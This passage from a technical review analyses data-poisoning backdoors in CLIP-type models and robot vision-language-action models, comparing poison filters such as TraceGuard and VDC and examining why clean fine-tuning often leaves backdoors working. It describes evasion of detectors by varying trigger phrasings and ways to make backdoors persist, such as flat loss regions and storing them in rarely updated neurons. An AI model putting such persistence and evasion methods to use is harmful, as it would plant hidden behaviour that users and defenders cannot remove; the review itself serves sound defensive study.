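This is a finer check than a single similarity score, and it requires no training on the suspect data. Like the similarity filter, though, it struggles with clean-label pairs, because their images and text don't contradict each other. Li and colleagues ran VDC on the 19 attacks they had used to test the similarity filter. It removed 98.4% of the poison in the patch attack, 14% in Shadowcast and 8% in CBV. On average, it removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23% of the clean ones. Web captions often mention things that the picture does not show, which probably explains much of the loss of clean pairs.

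PSBD, a 2025 method, was designed for image classifiers. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, randomly disables parts of it, and records how much its predictions change (the prediction shift). Predictions for clean pictures tend to shift because they depend on many features. The prediction for a triggered picture tends to stay the same because the link between trigger and target is strong enough to survive the disruption. PSBD flags the pictures whose predictions are unusually stable. The method depends on the backdoor surviving the disruption better than what the model learned from clean pictures, and an attack could violate that condition without making the pictures look any different.

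For generative models, Rong and colleagues proposed BYE (Believe Your Eyes) in 2025. As Li and colleagues describe it, BYE fine-tunes the model on the supplied data and then clusters the examples by the entropy of the model's attention weights. These weights determine how much each region of the picture contributes to the answer, and entropy measures how evenly they are spread. If four regions receive 25% each, the entropy is 1.39, but if one receives 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.17. Attention tends to concentrate on a small patch that decides the answer, so poisoned examples form a group with low entropy.

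BYE needs no clean reference data or second model, but its signal depends on the trigger occupying a small area. A faint overlay across the whole picture, or a trigger that is an ordinary concept, might not concentrate attention in the same way. The two comparisons of data filters discussed here, by Li and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, do not include BYE.

### Agreement across the dataset

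TraceGuard, the detector that Li and colleagues developed, builds on their argument that poisoned pairs work only by pushing the model in the same direction. They express this as a lower bound:

$$
\max_{z} I(z)\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\epsilon\,|\mathcal{Z}|}
$$

I(z) is the combined influence on training of the poisoned pairs that share pattern z, relative to the size of the poison set. κ is the smallest change in the model that counts as a successful attack, ε is the poisoning rate, and |𝒵| is the number of patterns the attacker uses. R is the remainder left out of the approximation, and is assumed to be smaller than κ. The lower the poisoning rate, the more strongly at least one group of pairs must influence training.

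A defender cannot observe this influence before training. TraceGuard instead uses vectors from an unmodified public CLIP model to measure six features of the dataset that such a group might disturb. The table shows how each feature applies to the patched dog image captioned "a dog on a beach next to a banana".

| Feature | What it measures | Effect expected for the patched dog |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | similarity between this caption and the captions of the 10 most similar pictures | lower, since captions of other dog photos mention no banana |
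| Text-to-image support | similarity between this picture and the pictures with the 10 most similar captions | lower if some of those pictures show bananas |
| Neighbour disagreement | difference between the pairs reached through image neighbours first and through text neighbours first | higher, since one route leads towards dogs and the other partly towards bananas |
| Support gap | loss of similarity when the same neighbours are compared in the other medium | higher |
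| Phrase frequency | share of captions that contain this caption's most common phrase | higher if many poisoned captions repeat "a banana" |
| Erasure gain | improvement in image-to-text support after deleting one phrase | higher, since without the banana the caption fits the other dogs |

Clean pairs can have extreme values too, especially those with rare subjects. TraceGuard therefore ranks the whole dataset in five ways, each based on a different feature or combination of features, and counts how many times each pair appears in the top 10%. It then looks for a cut-off that separates pairs with high counts from the rest. If the pairs above the cut-off share a phrase that is uncommon elsewhere, TraceGuard can instead select every pair containing the phrase. If they share no such phrase, it looks for a sharp drop in the feature values. The number of pairs it removes depends on the dataset,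 so the defender does not need to know the poisoning rate.

Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones, and it caught at least 90% of the poisoned pairs in every case. After training on the filtered data, measured attack success was 1% or lower for 13 of the attacks. In five attacks that Li and colleagues examined more closely, success rates were at most 3.2% with TraceGuard's adaptive cut-off, compared with 59% to 100% for a version that always removed 5% of the data.

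These results come from TraceGuard's own developers, and their stress tests were less encouraging. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data from single-source datasets that contained no poison, and 20% from a mixture of sources. An attacker who knew the method could sometimes evade it by varying the wording. In an attack on image retrieval, using two alternative phrasings reduced the share of poison found from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Against BadCLIP++, varying the text made no difference to detection. Using four phrasings and changing the images as well reduced detection to 1%, but it also weakened the attack, whose success rate with no defence in place fell from 87% to 8%.

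The results on BadCLIP++ also conflict with each other. TraceGuard found 100% of the poison in the main comparison, where the removal figures imply a poisoning rate of about 0.3%. In another experiment, which varied the rate, it found none at any of the four nonzero rates below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. The second experiment resampled the clean and poisoned pairs, and the rules for choosing a cut-off may be sensitive to such changes. Until someone explains the difference, the 100% figure is weak evidence that TraceGuard would find this attack at realistic rates.

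### The same filters against BadCLIP++

Liang and colleagues tested DAO, VDC and PSBD on their own attack and ten others. The table shows the share of poisoned pairs each filter removed, with the share of clean pairs it removed in brackets. The comparison includes no clean-pair figures for DAO. BadNets uses the plain patch, and WaNet slightly warps the whole picture.

| Filter | BadNets | Faint overlay | WaNet | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
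|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAO | 78.32% | 94.32% | 93.25% | 72.82% | 68.38% |
| VDC | 89.23% (28.85%) | 87.52% (22.67%) | 86.71% (28.53%) | 64.35% (22.85%) | 58.21% (29.43%) |
| PSBD | 94.20% (49.90%) | 91.40% (49.90%) | 8.70% (49.70%) | 92.80% (50.20%) | 0.30% (50.40%) |

BadCLIP++ has the lowest detection rate with every filter, but DAO and VDC still find more than half of its poison, so the claim that it evades data filters is only really true of PSBD. VDC's detection rate may also depend on the set-up. Li and colleagues measured 89.7% on BadCLIP++ instead of 58.2%, while losing about the same share of clean pairs.

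PSBD removed half of the clean data but almost none of the poison, whereas discarding pairs at random would have removed the same share of each. Liang and colleagues attribute this to their poisoned pairs being too entangled with clean data to tell apart. That could explain a detection rate near 50%, but not one near zero, which means that PSBD did distinguish the poison from much of the clean data but kept the poison and discarded clean pairs. Predictions for the BadCLIP++ pictures were presumably less stable than for most clean pictures, the opposite of what PSBD assumes. A defender could not simply reverse the rule, because the reversed version would keep 94% of the BadNets poison.

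DAO caught 78.32% of the poison on BadNets, which is surprisingly low given that Huang and colleagues could catch 95% of the poison in a patch attack while losing 0.3% of the clean pairs. The threshold may explain part of the difference, since a cut-off that flags fewer pairs would remove less poison and less clean data. The share of poison removed therefore means little without the share of clean data removed.

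The poisoning rate is a less likely cause. BadCLIP++ uses a rate of 0.3%, which would put about six poisoned pairs in a sample of 2,048. That is well below the 16 neighbours that DAO examines by default. In the original experiments, patch detection was perfect at both 0.1% and 1%. The encoder type is also unlikely to be the cause, since both groups used a ResNet-50.

The way the model learned the backdoor may matter more. Huang and colleagues trained from scratch for 30 rounds on the poisoned data, while Liang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's released CLIP for only 10 rounds at a very low learning rate. Lighter training may leave triggered pictures closer to their original neighbours. If the vectors came from a model that was not trained on the poisoned data, a small patch would hardly isolate a picture.

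That last possibility might explain a third set of results. When Li and colleagues ran the density detector, it caught 4.8% of the patch poison while removing 4.95% of the clean pairs, which is no better than chance. It removed nothing in three of their 19 tests. They assume the defender filters the data before any training, whereas the original method depends on a model that has already learned the backdoor. Whichever explanation is right, the detector's near-perfect scores apply to the full procedure of training, scoring and retraining, not to a quick scan with a public model.

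The design of BadCLIP++ probably explains the further drop from 78% to 68%. Its triggered pictures cluster tightly near real pictures of the target, so each has close neighbours, both poisoned and clean, and its local density looks more normal. The drop is modest, and the older BadCLIP attack is already at 73%.

### What remains after filtering

A backdoor depends on the poisoned pairs that survive filtering. If these detection rates applied to the 1,500 poisoned and 498,500 clean pairs that Liang and colleagues used, the following numbers of pairs would remain.

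| Filter and attack | Poisoned pairs left | Clean pairs left | New poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,500 | 498,500 | 0.30% |
| DAO, BadCLIP++ | 474 | unknown | about 0.1% |
| VDC, BadCLIP++ | 627 | 351,800 | 0.18% |
| PSBD, BadCLIP++ | 1,496 | 247,300 | 0.60% |
| DAO, BadNets | 325 | unknown | about 0.07% |
| VDC, BadNets | 162 | 354,700 | 0.046% |
| PSBD, BadNets | 87 | 249,700 | 0.035% |

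The rates for DAO assume that it removed no more than about a tenth of the clean data. On BadCLIP++, PSBD discards half of the clean pairs but only four or five poisoned ones, so the poisoning rate doubles. Even its best result in the table, on BadNets, leaves 87 poisoned pairs at a rate of 0.035%, which is above the 0.01% that was enough for the original attack on CLIP. Using DAO and VDC together on BadCLIP++ would leave about 198 poisoned pairs if the two filters made their mistakes independently, but both may well miss the same inconspicuous pairs.

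These numbers don't show whether the backdoor would still form. The original attack trained a model from scratch, while this one fine-tunes an existing model. The surviving pairs are also not a random sample. They may be the least suspicious because they carry the trigger's signal weakly, or because the attacker chose them well. Finding out would require training a model on the filtered data and measuring its attack success rate. Liang and colleagues report the shares these three filters removed, but not success rates after retraining.

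Huang and colleagues did retrain models after removing 10% of the data. As with the similarity filter, the number of poisoned pairs that survived was a poor guide to whether the attack still worked. In the attack with three triggers and different targets, the cut must have caught at least 95% of the poison, since DAO caught that much while discarding only 4.3% of the clean pairs. At most about 115 of some 2,300 poisoned pairs were left, yet the attack still succeeded 15% of the time. In the clean-label attack, the same cut caught slightly less than 95% of the poison and left at least 80 of about 1,600 poisoned pairs, but the success rate fell from 95% to zero.

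Li and colleagues retrained models after using VDC, the density detector and TraceGuard. Their BadCLIP++ experiment is the closest available test of whether an attack can succeed with the few poisoned pairs that a detector misses. VDC removed 89.7% of the poisoned pairs. At the implied poisoning rate of 0.3% in a set of 100,000 pairs, about 31 of 300 remained. The attack success rate fell by only 24 percentage points, from roughly 90%. The models' clean accuracy was about 98%, so the classification task was much easier than ImageNet, and an attack may need fewer pairs to succeed on it. Still, the result suggests that the 627 pairs VDC would leave in the larger dataset could be enough for an attack.

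TraceGuard had a similar result against ToxicTextCLIP, the attack that works through the wording of captions. It removed 91% of the attack's poisoned pairs, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues separated the effect of the missed poison from the effect of the lost clean data.

| Pairs removed before training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 81.2% |
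| those TraceGuard selected, poisoned and clean | 91.7% |
| only the poisoned pairs TraceGuard found | 79.0% |
| all poisoned pairs | 1.6% |

Removing only the poison that TraceGuard found barely weakened the attack, while removing all the poison almost eliminated it. The pairs TraceGuard missed, less than a tenth of the poison, were therefore enough to sustain the backdoor. Removing clean pairs as well may have strengthened the attack slightly, since it raises the share of poison among the remaining pairs, but each result comes from a single training run.

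The retraining results for the plain patch attack are less informative. Li and colleagues report changes in the success rate in steps of 12.5 percentage points, which suggests they measured success on only eight pictures. The density detector removed 4.8% of the patch poison and the success rate fell by 62.5 points, while TraceGuard removed all of it and the rate fell by 37.5. Each filter was compared with its own undefended model, and these models evidently differed in how well they had learned the backdoor. The BadCLIP++ results are more reliable because Li and colleagues repeated the training three times for TraceGuard and its controls. The average success rate was 4.2% after TraceGuard's filtering, 5.6% after removing exactly the poisoned pairs, and 88.8% after removing the same number of pairs at random.

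## Why training on clean data may leave a backdoor in place

When enough poisoned pairs survive filtering to form a backdoor, the other common remedy is clean fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data without poisoned pairs, using the ordinary objective. Its basic weakness is that clean data doesn't contain the trigger. If a model matches images of patched dogs with "a photo of a banana", a clean batch will only have images of unpatched dogs with dog captions. The loss is computed only on the clean pairs, so it would be the same whether or not the model responded to the patch.

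Training on clean data can still change the network's response to the trigger, because the same parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) process both ordinary and triggered pictures. Adjusting them for ordinary pictures may weaken the backdoor, leave it unchanged or even strengthen it, but any change is a side effect.

### A model with two parameters

Suppose a model gives each picture a banana score of *a·x* + *b·z*, where *x* measures how strongly the picture shows banana features and *z* measures how strongly it shows patch-like features. After poisoned training, *a* and *b* are both 1, so a real banana (*x* = 1, *z* = 0) and a patched dog (*x* = 0, *z* = 1) both score 1. Clean fine-tuning then minimises half the squared difference between the score and the correct value, which is 1 for bananas and 0 for everything else.

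The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient by an amount that depends on the learning rate, η. An ordinary dog image has *x* = 0 and *z* = 0, so it scores zero whatever the value of *b*. The gradient for *b* is therefore also zero, and *b* stays at 1 however long training lasts.

But some clean pictures may have features that weakly resemble the patch's, perhaps because they show square logos. If *z* is 0.1, the score is 0.1*b* instead of zero, and each step multiplies *b* by 1 − η*z*². The table shows how many steps it takes to halve *b* if every training picture is like this.

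| Patch-like features in clean pictures (*z*) | Learning rate | Steps to halve *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | never |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 6,931 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 693 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 173 |

An attacker could also design a trigger that produces banana features, so that a triggered dog has *x* = 0.9 and *z* = 0. Its score then depends only on *a*. Clean pictures of bananas keep *a* at 1, so the triggered dog still scores 0.9.

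### How far fine-tuning moves the model

In the example, a learning rate ten times lower means ten times as many steps. Developers still prefer low rates and short runs, because fine-tuning can also damage what the model already does well. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) measured this damage on a CLIP model with a patch backdoor. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on clean data lowered its accuracy from 63.2% to 56.5% on SUN397, a test of scene recognition, and from 63.8% to 52.4% on CIFAR100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Training harder to remove a suspected backdoor can therefore lower a model's accuracy even if it never had one.

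Clean fine-tuning may also leave a backdoor in place because the model has little left to learn. According to *Selective Amnesia* (2022), a well-trained classifier with a backdoor already has a small loss on clean data, so clean fine-tuning hardly changes its weights or disturbs the backdoor. The problem is worst when the clean dataset is smaller than about 10% of the original training data. This argument probably applies less to CLIP, because a contrastive loss compares even a correct caption with all the others in its batch and so usually stays well above zero.

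Fine-tuning on more clean data does not always remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the clean and backdoor losses while fine-tuning models with four different backdoors on all the available clean samples. The models often stayed in a region where the backdoor loss was low, meaning the backdoor still worked. Pushing the weights further from their starting values weakened the backdoors and preserved clean performance, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had left the weights too close to those values.

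Freezing the image encoder during clean fine-tuning leaves any backdoor inside it unchanged. The later layers may still learn to use the encoder's output differently, so the model can stop giving the attacker's intended answer even though the encoder still reacts to the trigger.

### The effect of one clean step

Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much a single step of clean fine-tuning can harm a backdoor. They define the backdoor loss, L_bd, as the training loss on a test set of triggered inputs, so a low value means that the backdoor works well. Let g_bd be the gradient of this loss and g_ft the gradient of the loss on the clean fine-tuning data. One clean step changes the parameters by −η g_ft. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the resulting change in the backdoor loss:

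$$
\Delta L_{bd} = -\eta\,\langle g_{bd}, g_{ft}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g_{ft}^{\top} H\, g_{ft}
$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive when a small step that lowers the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss at some point along the step, and it describes how quickly the slope of that loss changes.

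Now let κ be an upper limit on that curvature in every direction along the step. The last product is then at most κ‖g_ft‖², where ‖g_ft‖ is the length of the clean gradient, which gives the bound:

$$
\Delta L_{bd} \le -\eta\,\langle g_{bd}, g_{ft}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\|g_{ft}\|^2
$$

The table applies it to invented values, with an inner product of 0.1, κ = 10 and ‖g_ft‖ = 2.

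| Learning rate (η) | First term | Second term | Bound on the change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.0001 | +0.00002 | −0.00008 |
| 0.005 | −0.0005 | +0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.001 | +0.002 | +0.001 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the backdoor loss falls by at least 0.00008, so the clean step slightly strengthens the backdoor. The bound's second term grows with the square of the learning rate and exceeds the first above 0.005. In general, the bound crosses zero at η = 2⟨g_bd, g_ft⟩ / (κ‖g_ft‖²).

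Even when the bound is positive, the model may not forget the backdoor. At a learning rate of 0.01, the backdoor loss may rise by up to 0.001, but κ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and the step may go in a flatter one. If the loss did not curve at all along the step, it would fall by 0.001.

Proving that a step weakens the backdoor requires a lower limit on the change in backdoor loss. For example, if the inner product were −0.1 and the loss did not curve downwards along the step, a learning rate of 0.01 would raise the backdoor loss by at least 0.001. The attack success rate might still not drop, because an attack on zero-shot classification succeeds whenever the attacker's caption ranks first, however small the margin.

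### Overlap with real pictures of the target

The sign of the inner product depends partly on how the model represents triggered pictures. BadCLIP++ redesigns the trigger so that these representations lie near those of real banana pictures. Clean training on bananas should therefore preserve the features that the backdoor uses, as with the trigger that scores 0.9 through *a* in the two-parameter example.

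Liang and colleagues present a theorem that overlap makes the clean and backdoor gradients point in compatible directions. Let u, of length m, be the average image vector of the target (here, bananas) minus that of other pictures. Let Δ, of length at most ε, be the average vector of triggered pictures minus that of bananas. The proof represents the clean gradient by u and the backdoor gradient by u + Δ. Their inner product is at least m(m − ε), so it is positive whenever m is larger than ε. For example, if m = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the inner product is at least 0.30.

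These gradients are with respect to image vectors, but training changes parameters. A parameter change can move the vectors more easily in some directions than in others, and the condition number is the ratio between the easiest and the hardest direction. The theorem requires m to exceed ε times this ratio. The ratio would have to be below 6 in the example, and it is usually far higher in large networks.

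The more serious weakness is that the proof takes the choice of u and u + Δ as given instead of deriving it from CLIP's loss. Using u treats clean training as if it only separated bananas from everything else, but most clean pairs have nothing to do with bananas. The proof also assumes that a parameter change moves the vectors of clean and triggered pictures in the same way, but in a network with a backdoor, the two kinds of picture can activate different features.

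Direct measurements of the gradients are therefore more informative than the theorem. The table compares BadCLIP++ with its predecessor, BadCLIP, before and after fine-tuning on clean data with CleanCLIP, Bansal and colleagues' repair method.

| Model | Mean cosine | Middle half of batches | Batches with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 0.035 | −0.107 to 0.174 | 75.0% |
| BadCLIP++, fine-tuned | 0.045 | −0.043 to 0.121 | 92.2% |
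| BadCLIP | −0.001 | −0.116 to 0.106 | 42.2% |
| BadCLIP, fine-tuned | −0.008 | −0.112 to 0.169 | 39.1% |

A cosine of 0.035 corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees, so the gradients are almost perpendicular on average, and in a quarter of the batches they oppose each other. Liang and colleagues also measured only the stage at which triggered pictures already lay close to the target, which favours their explanation. One row of the table must be wrong, because if a quarter of the batches had a cosine of −0.043 or lower, at most 75% could have had a positive one, not the reported 92.2%.

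The difference between the two attacks fits the idea that overlap reduces conflict between clean training and the backdoor. But a backdoor can evidently last without aligned gradients, since BadCLIP's gradients show no alignment and it still had a success rate of 92.5% after ordinary clean fine-tuning.

Overlap also helps a backdoor survive when the encoder is frozen. Liang and colleagues trained a new ImageNet classifier on each poisoned model's image vectors, using clean labelled pictures. The attack then succeeded 0.19% of the time with the plain patch and 87.43% of the time with BadCLIP++. The encoder's response to the trigger was intact in both cases. Pictures with the plain patch probably produced vectors unlike any the new classifier had seen, while those with the BadCLIP++ trigger produced vectors that resembled real examples of the target.

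*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a backdoor as a task that the model remembers. It notes that methods for finding and removing a backdoor's parameters struggle when clean and backdoor features are entangled. Such targeted repair differs from fine-tuning on clean data, but the obstacle is similar, because removing the shared features would also damage normal performance.

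### Flat regions of the loss

The bound also depends on κ, the curvature of the backdoor loss around the poisoned model. If the loss is flat there, the parameters can move some distance before the backdoor weakens. Halving κ doubles the learning rate at which the bound crosses zero.

BadCLIP++ uses two additional penalties to keep the model in such a region. The first, ALIGN, penalises low similarity between triggered pictures and their captions. The second, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to parameters that matter for ordinary performance. An attacker must control training to use either penalty. Liang and colleagues estimated the largest curvature of the backdoor loss at 160,000 for BadCLIP++ and 327,000 for BadCLIP. The lower curvature is consistent with the prediction, but the penalties may not be the cause, because BadCLIP++ also uses a different trigger and different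 captions.

In their theoretical argument for flatness, they write the ALIGN loss as half a sum of squared errors and make the doubtful assumption that each error's slope and curvature shrink in proportion to the error itself. If so, the loss would be almost flat near a perfect fit. But the assumption fails even for a simple bowl-shaped loss, ½*x*², where the error is *x*. The error's slope is always 1, so the loss has a curvature of 1 everywhere, including at the bottom. A low ALIGN loss therefore doesn't guarantee a flat region. The bound also depends on the curvature of the full backdoor loss, part of which they leave as an unspecified constant.

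By contrast, *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) finds that the loss surface of a model with a backdoor is less smooth than that of a benign model, and claims that smoothing the surface removes the backdoor. The two findings are compatible, because Liang and colleagues compared two poisoned models and found only that one was less sharply curved than the other. Flatness may help a specially trained backdoor last, but it is not a general property of backdoors.

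### Where the proof of persistence stops

Liang and colleagues describe their analysis as the first theoretical proof that an attack persists. Their abstract mentions a "non-increasing upper bound" on the attack success rate, but such a bound would not show persistence, because a success rate that fell to zero would also satisfy it. The derivation limits how much the backdoor loss can rise after one training step on clean data. This limit is valid if its assumptions hold, but it covers much less than a normal fine-tuning run.

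The step has to be small, and the reported settings suggest that it was too large. With a cosine of 0.035, a curvature of 160,000 and two gradients of equal length, the bound crosses zero at a learning rate of about 0.00000044. The clean fine-tuning used 0.0000045, roughly ten times as much. For the bound to cross zero at that rate instead, the backdoor gradient would have to be about ten times as long as the clean one, which is unlikely for a backdoor that already works almost perfectly. The fine-tuning also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, while the derivation assumes plain gradient descent.

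BadCLIP++ still kept almost all of its success in that experiment. The bound is a worst case, and most directions are probably much flatter than the sharpest one. The experiment is evidence that the attack lasts under those conditions, but the proof doesn't explain why.

A single step is also a small part of fine-tuning. Ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs in batches of 64 take about 15,600 steps, and each step changes both gradients. The argument holds for the whole run only if the gradients stay aligned and the curvature stays limited throughout.

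The proof handles this by assuming that the fine-tuned model stays in a small region around the poisoned one, where the ALIGN loss is low. Liang and colleagues write that ALIGN and EWC enforce this in practice, but the attacker applies those penalties while training the poisoned model. Someone who later downloads the model and fine-tunes it normally applies neither, and may use a higher learning rate or very different data. An attacker who only supplies poisoned data can't apply the penalties either, so this part of the argument doesn't cover data-only attacks.

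### Parameters that later training barely changes

A backdoor could also survive because the attacker stores it where fine-tuning has little effect. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for vision-language-action models, which use pictures and an instruction to control a robot. Its attack, INFUSE, assumes that the attacker controls the base model before its release, after which users adapt it to their own robots and tasks.

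Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how much each module changed. They measured the average change in the parameters, the same change weighted by how strongly the loss depends on each parameter, and the change in the module's output for identical inputs. The parameters of the action head, which produces the robot's movements, and of the module that reads the robot's own position changed 100 to 1,000 times more than those of the image encoder, the projector and the language model. INFUSE trains the backdoor into these last three, more stable modules and freezes the rest.

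Small changes to individual parameters can still add up. If one module has 10,000 times as many parameters as another and each changes a hundredth as much, both modules move the same total distance. The comparison of outputs is therefore important because it directly measures how far a module's behaviour has shifted. The ranking may also depend on how users train. A much higher learning rate for the image encoder would change it more than the experiments suggest.

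INFUSE kept an average success rate of 91.0% in simulation after clean fine-tuning, compared with 38.8% for BadVLA, an earlier attack. This supports the idea that where a backdoor is stored affects whether it survives, but it doesn't isolate that effect because the two attacks also train the model differently. BadVLA manipulates the model's internal features without changing the target actions, while INFUSE trains the model on complete demonstrations of the attacker's actions.

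*ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to individual neurons. In the version of the attack that requires access to the model, the attacker runs ordinary data through it to find neurons that are almost inactive. The attack then changes only those neurons' parameters, which make up about 1.8% of the adjustable parameters in OpenVLA-7B, an open robot model.

Chen and colleagues argue that such a backdoor would survive later clean training because that training would barely update the inactive neurons. This is a reasonable expectation because the gradient for a neuron's outgoing connections is proportional to its activity. But they don't report attack success after clean fine-tuning. A new task could activate neurons that were inactive on the original data. And AdamW, which they used for their own training, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its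 gradients, so a small gradient doesn't always mean a small update.

### Many clean updates

The opposing account is that clean training gradually removes a backdoor. Liang and colleagues call this gradient dilution and use it to explain why earlier attacks on CLIP fade. At a low poisoning rate, few updates reinforce the backdoor, and the many clean updates pull the vectors of triggered pictures back towards their normal positions. During clean fine-tuning, no updates reinforce the backdoor.

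The one-step bound allows for this even if the gradients are perpendicular. With an inner product of zero and the other values from the example, a learning rate of 0.001 permits a rise in backdoor loss of 0.00002 per step. If those values stayed the same, 15,600 steps would permit a rise of about 0.31. However, a large number of clean images is not enough by itself to erase a backdoor. In the two-parameter example, training on a million ordinary dog images would leave *b* at 1. The clean updates have to change parameters that the backdoor uses in a way that weakens it.

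Chen and colleagues measured such a conflict in a robot model. When they adapted BadVLA to their setting, the cosine between its clean and backdoor gradients settled at about −0.4, while with their own method it stayed near zero. They took these measurements while training the model on poisoned and clean data together, and the adapted attack had largely failed, with low success on both normal and triggered tasks. The negative cosine shows that clean training can oppose a backdoor, but this may not apply to a working backdoor during later fine-tuning.

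The best independent case for forgetting comes from image classifiers. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, studied a data-only attacker who poisons the training set once, after which the model's owner keeps updating it with clean data. They first prove that enough clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Such a loss has a single lowest point. Poisoning can shift the trained model away from the clean optimum by only a limited distance:

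$$
\|\theta_{mix}-\theta_0^*\| \le \frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla L_p(\theta_0^*)\|}{\alpha\sigma_p+(1-\alpha)\sigma_b}
$$

Here θ_mix is the poisoned model, θ₀* is the best model for clean data and α is the poisoning rate. ∇L_p is the gradient of the loss on poisoned examples, and σ_p and σ_b are the minimum curvatures of the poisoned and clean losses. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, with a clean loss of ½θ² and a poisoned loss of ½(θ − 1)². At a poisoning rate of 10%, training on the mixture ends at θ = 0.1, exactly the limit the formula gives. Clean fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.1 then shrinks θ by a tenth at every step, so it falls below 0.01 after 22 steps.

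According to the same analysis, a higher poisoning rate means more steps to reach a given distance from the clean optimum, and a large initial learning rate speeds up the return. But the analysis assumes strong convexity, which rules out the main difficulty, that the clean loss can be flat in some directions. In the two-parameter example, if no clean picture has patch-like features, the clean loss is the same for every value of *b*, so its gradient doesn't move *b* back to zero. Neural networks can likewise have many solutions that perform equally well on clean data, some with a backdoor and some without.

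Li, Bhagoji and colleagues ran experiments that do not depend on convexity, training small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes). They planted three kinds of backdoor (a patch, a faint overlay and a slight warping) at a poisoning rate of 10%, and each attack initially succeeded at least 99% of the time. Over 15 updates, they gradually rotated the digits or shifted the colours to imitate data that changes over time. The success rates of all three attacks declined on both datasets, while clean accuracy stayed about the same.

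This seems to contradict *Selective Amnesia*, but the conditions differ. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that fine-tuning is a poor defence for a model whose task stays the same. In their experiments, the data kept changing. Without updates, accuracy would have dropped from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the colour pictures. Fitting each round of new data therefore required changes to the model's parameters, whereas a classifier that already fits its clean data needs little change.

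The results are good evidence that ordinary backdoors can fade without any special repair, but weaker evidence about CLIP, because the networks were small and the attacks weren't designed to last. The decline also depended on the attacker poisoning the data only once. When Li, Bhagoji and colleagues let the attacker poison later updates too, the backdoors survived longer.

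## How long backdoors last in image-text matching models

In CLIP-type models, clean fine-tuning weakens most simple backdoors but often leaves them working. It has much less effect on attacks that optimize the trigger to produce features of the target. Most of the evidence comes from three research groups that planted backdoors in OpenAI's released CLIP, trained the models further on clean data, and measured how often the trigger still worked.

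### Success rates before and after

In the largest of these comparisons, Liang and colleagues tested BadCLIP++ alongside twelve earlier backdoor attacks. They planted the BadCLIP++ backdoor in OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000 from Conceptual Captions.

They then fine-tuned each poisoned model on 100,000 clean pairs from the same collection, using the ordinary contrastive loss and allowing every parameter in both encoders to change. Fine-tuning lasted 10 rounds, or about 15,600 steps. They tested the models on zero-shot classification of ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories and counted how many pictures with the trigger were classified as bananas.

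| Attack | Trigger | Success before | Success after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | plain patch | 97.00% | 64.52% | 67% |
| Blended | faint overlay | 99.62% | 57.85% | 58% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 98.37% | 32.45% | 33% |
| SIG | stripes across the picture | 89.48% | 80.38% | 90% |
| SSBA | hidden pattern, different in each picture | 50.28% | 3.80% | 8% |
| TrojVQA | small icon | 98.25% | 84.50% | 86% |
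| BadCLIP | tuned patch | 98.81% | 92.50% | 94% |
| BadCLIP++ | tuned patch resembling a QR code | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100% |

The last column shows persistence. The success rates of BadNets and WaNet were within two points of each other before fine-tuning and 32 points apart afterward. SIG started with a lower success rate than either and kept 90% of it, although it was not designed to survive fine-tuning.

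Even WaNet's remaining 32.45% success rate would be useful to an attacker. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker who tried three different pictures would have about a 69% chance that at least one worked. The table omits VL-Trojan and the attack by Yang and colleagues. Neither ever exceeded 3% on this task, so their low rates after fine-tuning are not evidence of forgetting.

Fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary classification. Accuracy fell from 59.69% to 55.38% for OpenAI's original model, which had no backdoor, and from 58.92% to 54.12% for the BadCLIP++ model. This is probably because 100,000 captions from one collection cover far less than the original 400 million pairs. Since both models lost more than four points, a drop in accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show that a backdoor has been removed.

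The BadCLIP++ backdoor survived this fine-tuning run with its result unchanged at 99.99%, but fine-tuning may still have weakened it. The banana caption may have kept first place by a much smaller margin, and the experiment can't show how close the backdoor came to failing.

### Data alone or control of training

In BadCLIP (Liang et al., 2024), the attacker tunes the trigger on the public CLIP model before poisoning any data, so that the embeddings of triggered images move closer to those of real images and descriptions of the target. The model then needs to change less to learn the backdoor, so clean training probably has less to undo. A different attack, also called *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao et al., 2023), keeps CLIP's weights frozen and trains only a small set of prompt parameters.

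Liang's BadCLIP works with the ordinary training objective, so an attacker who controls only the training data could use it. BadCLIP++ adds several components to BadCLIP, and Liang and colleagues measured the attack's success rate as they added each one.

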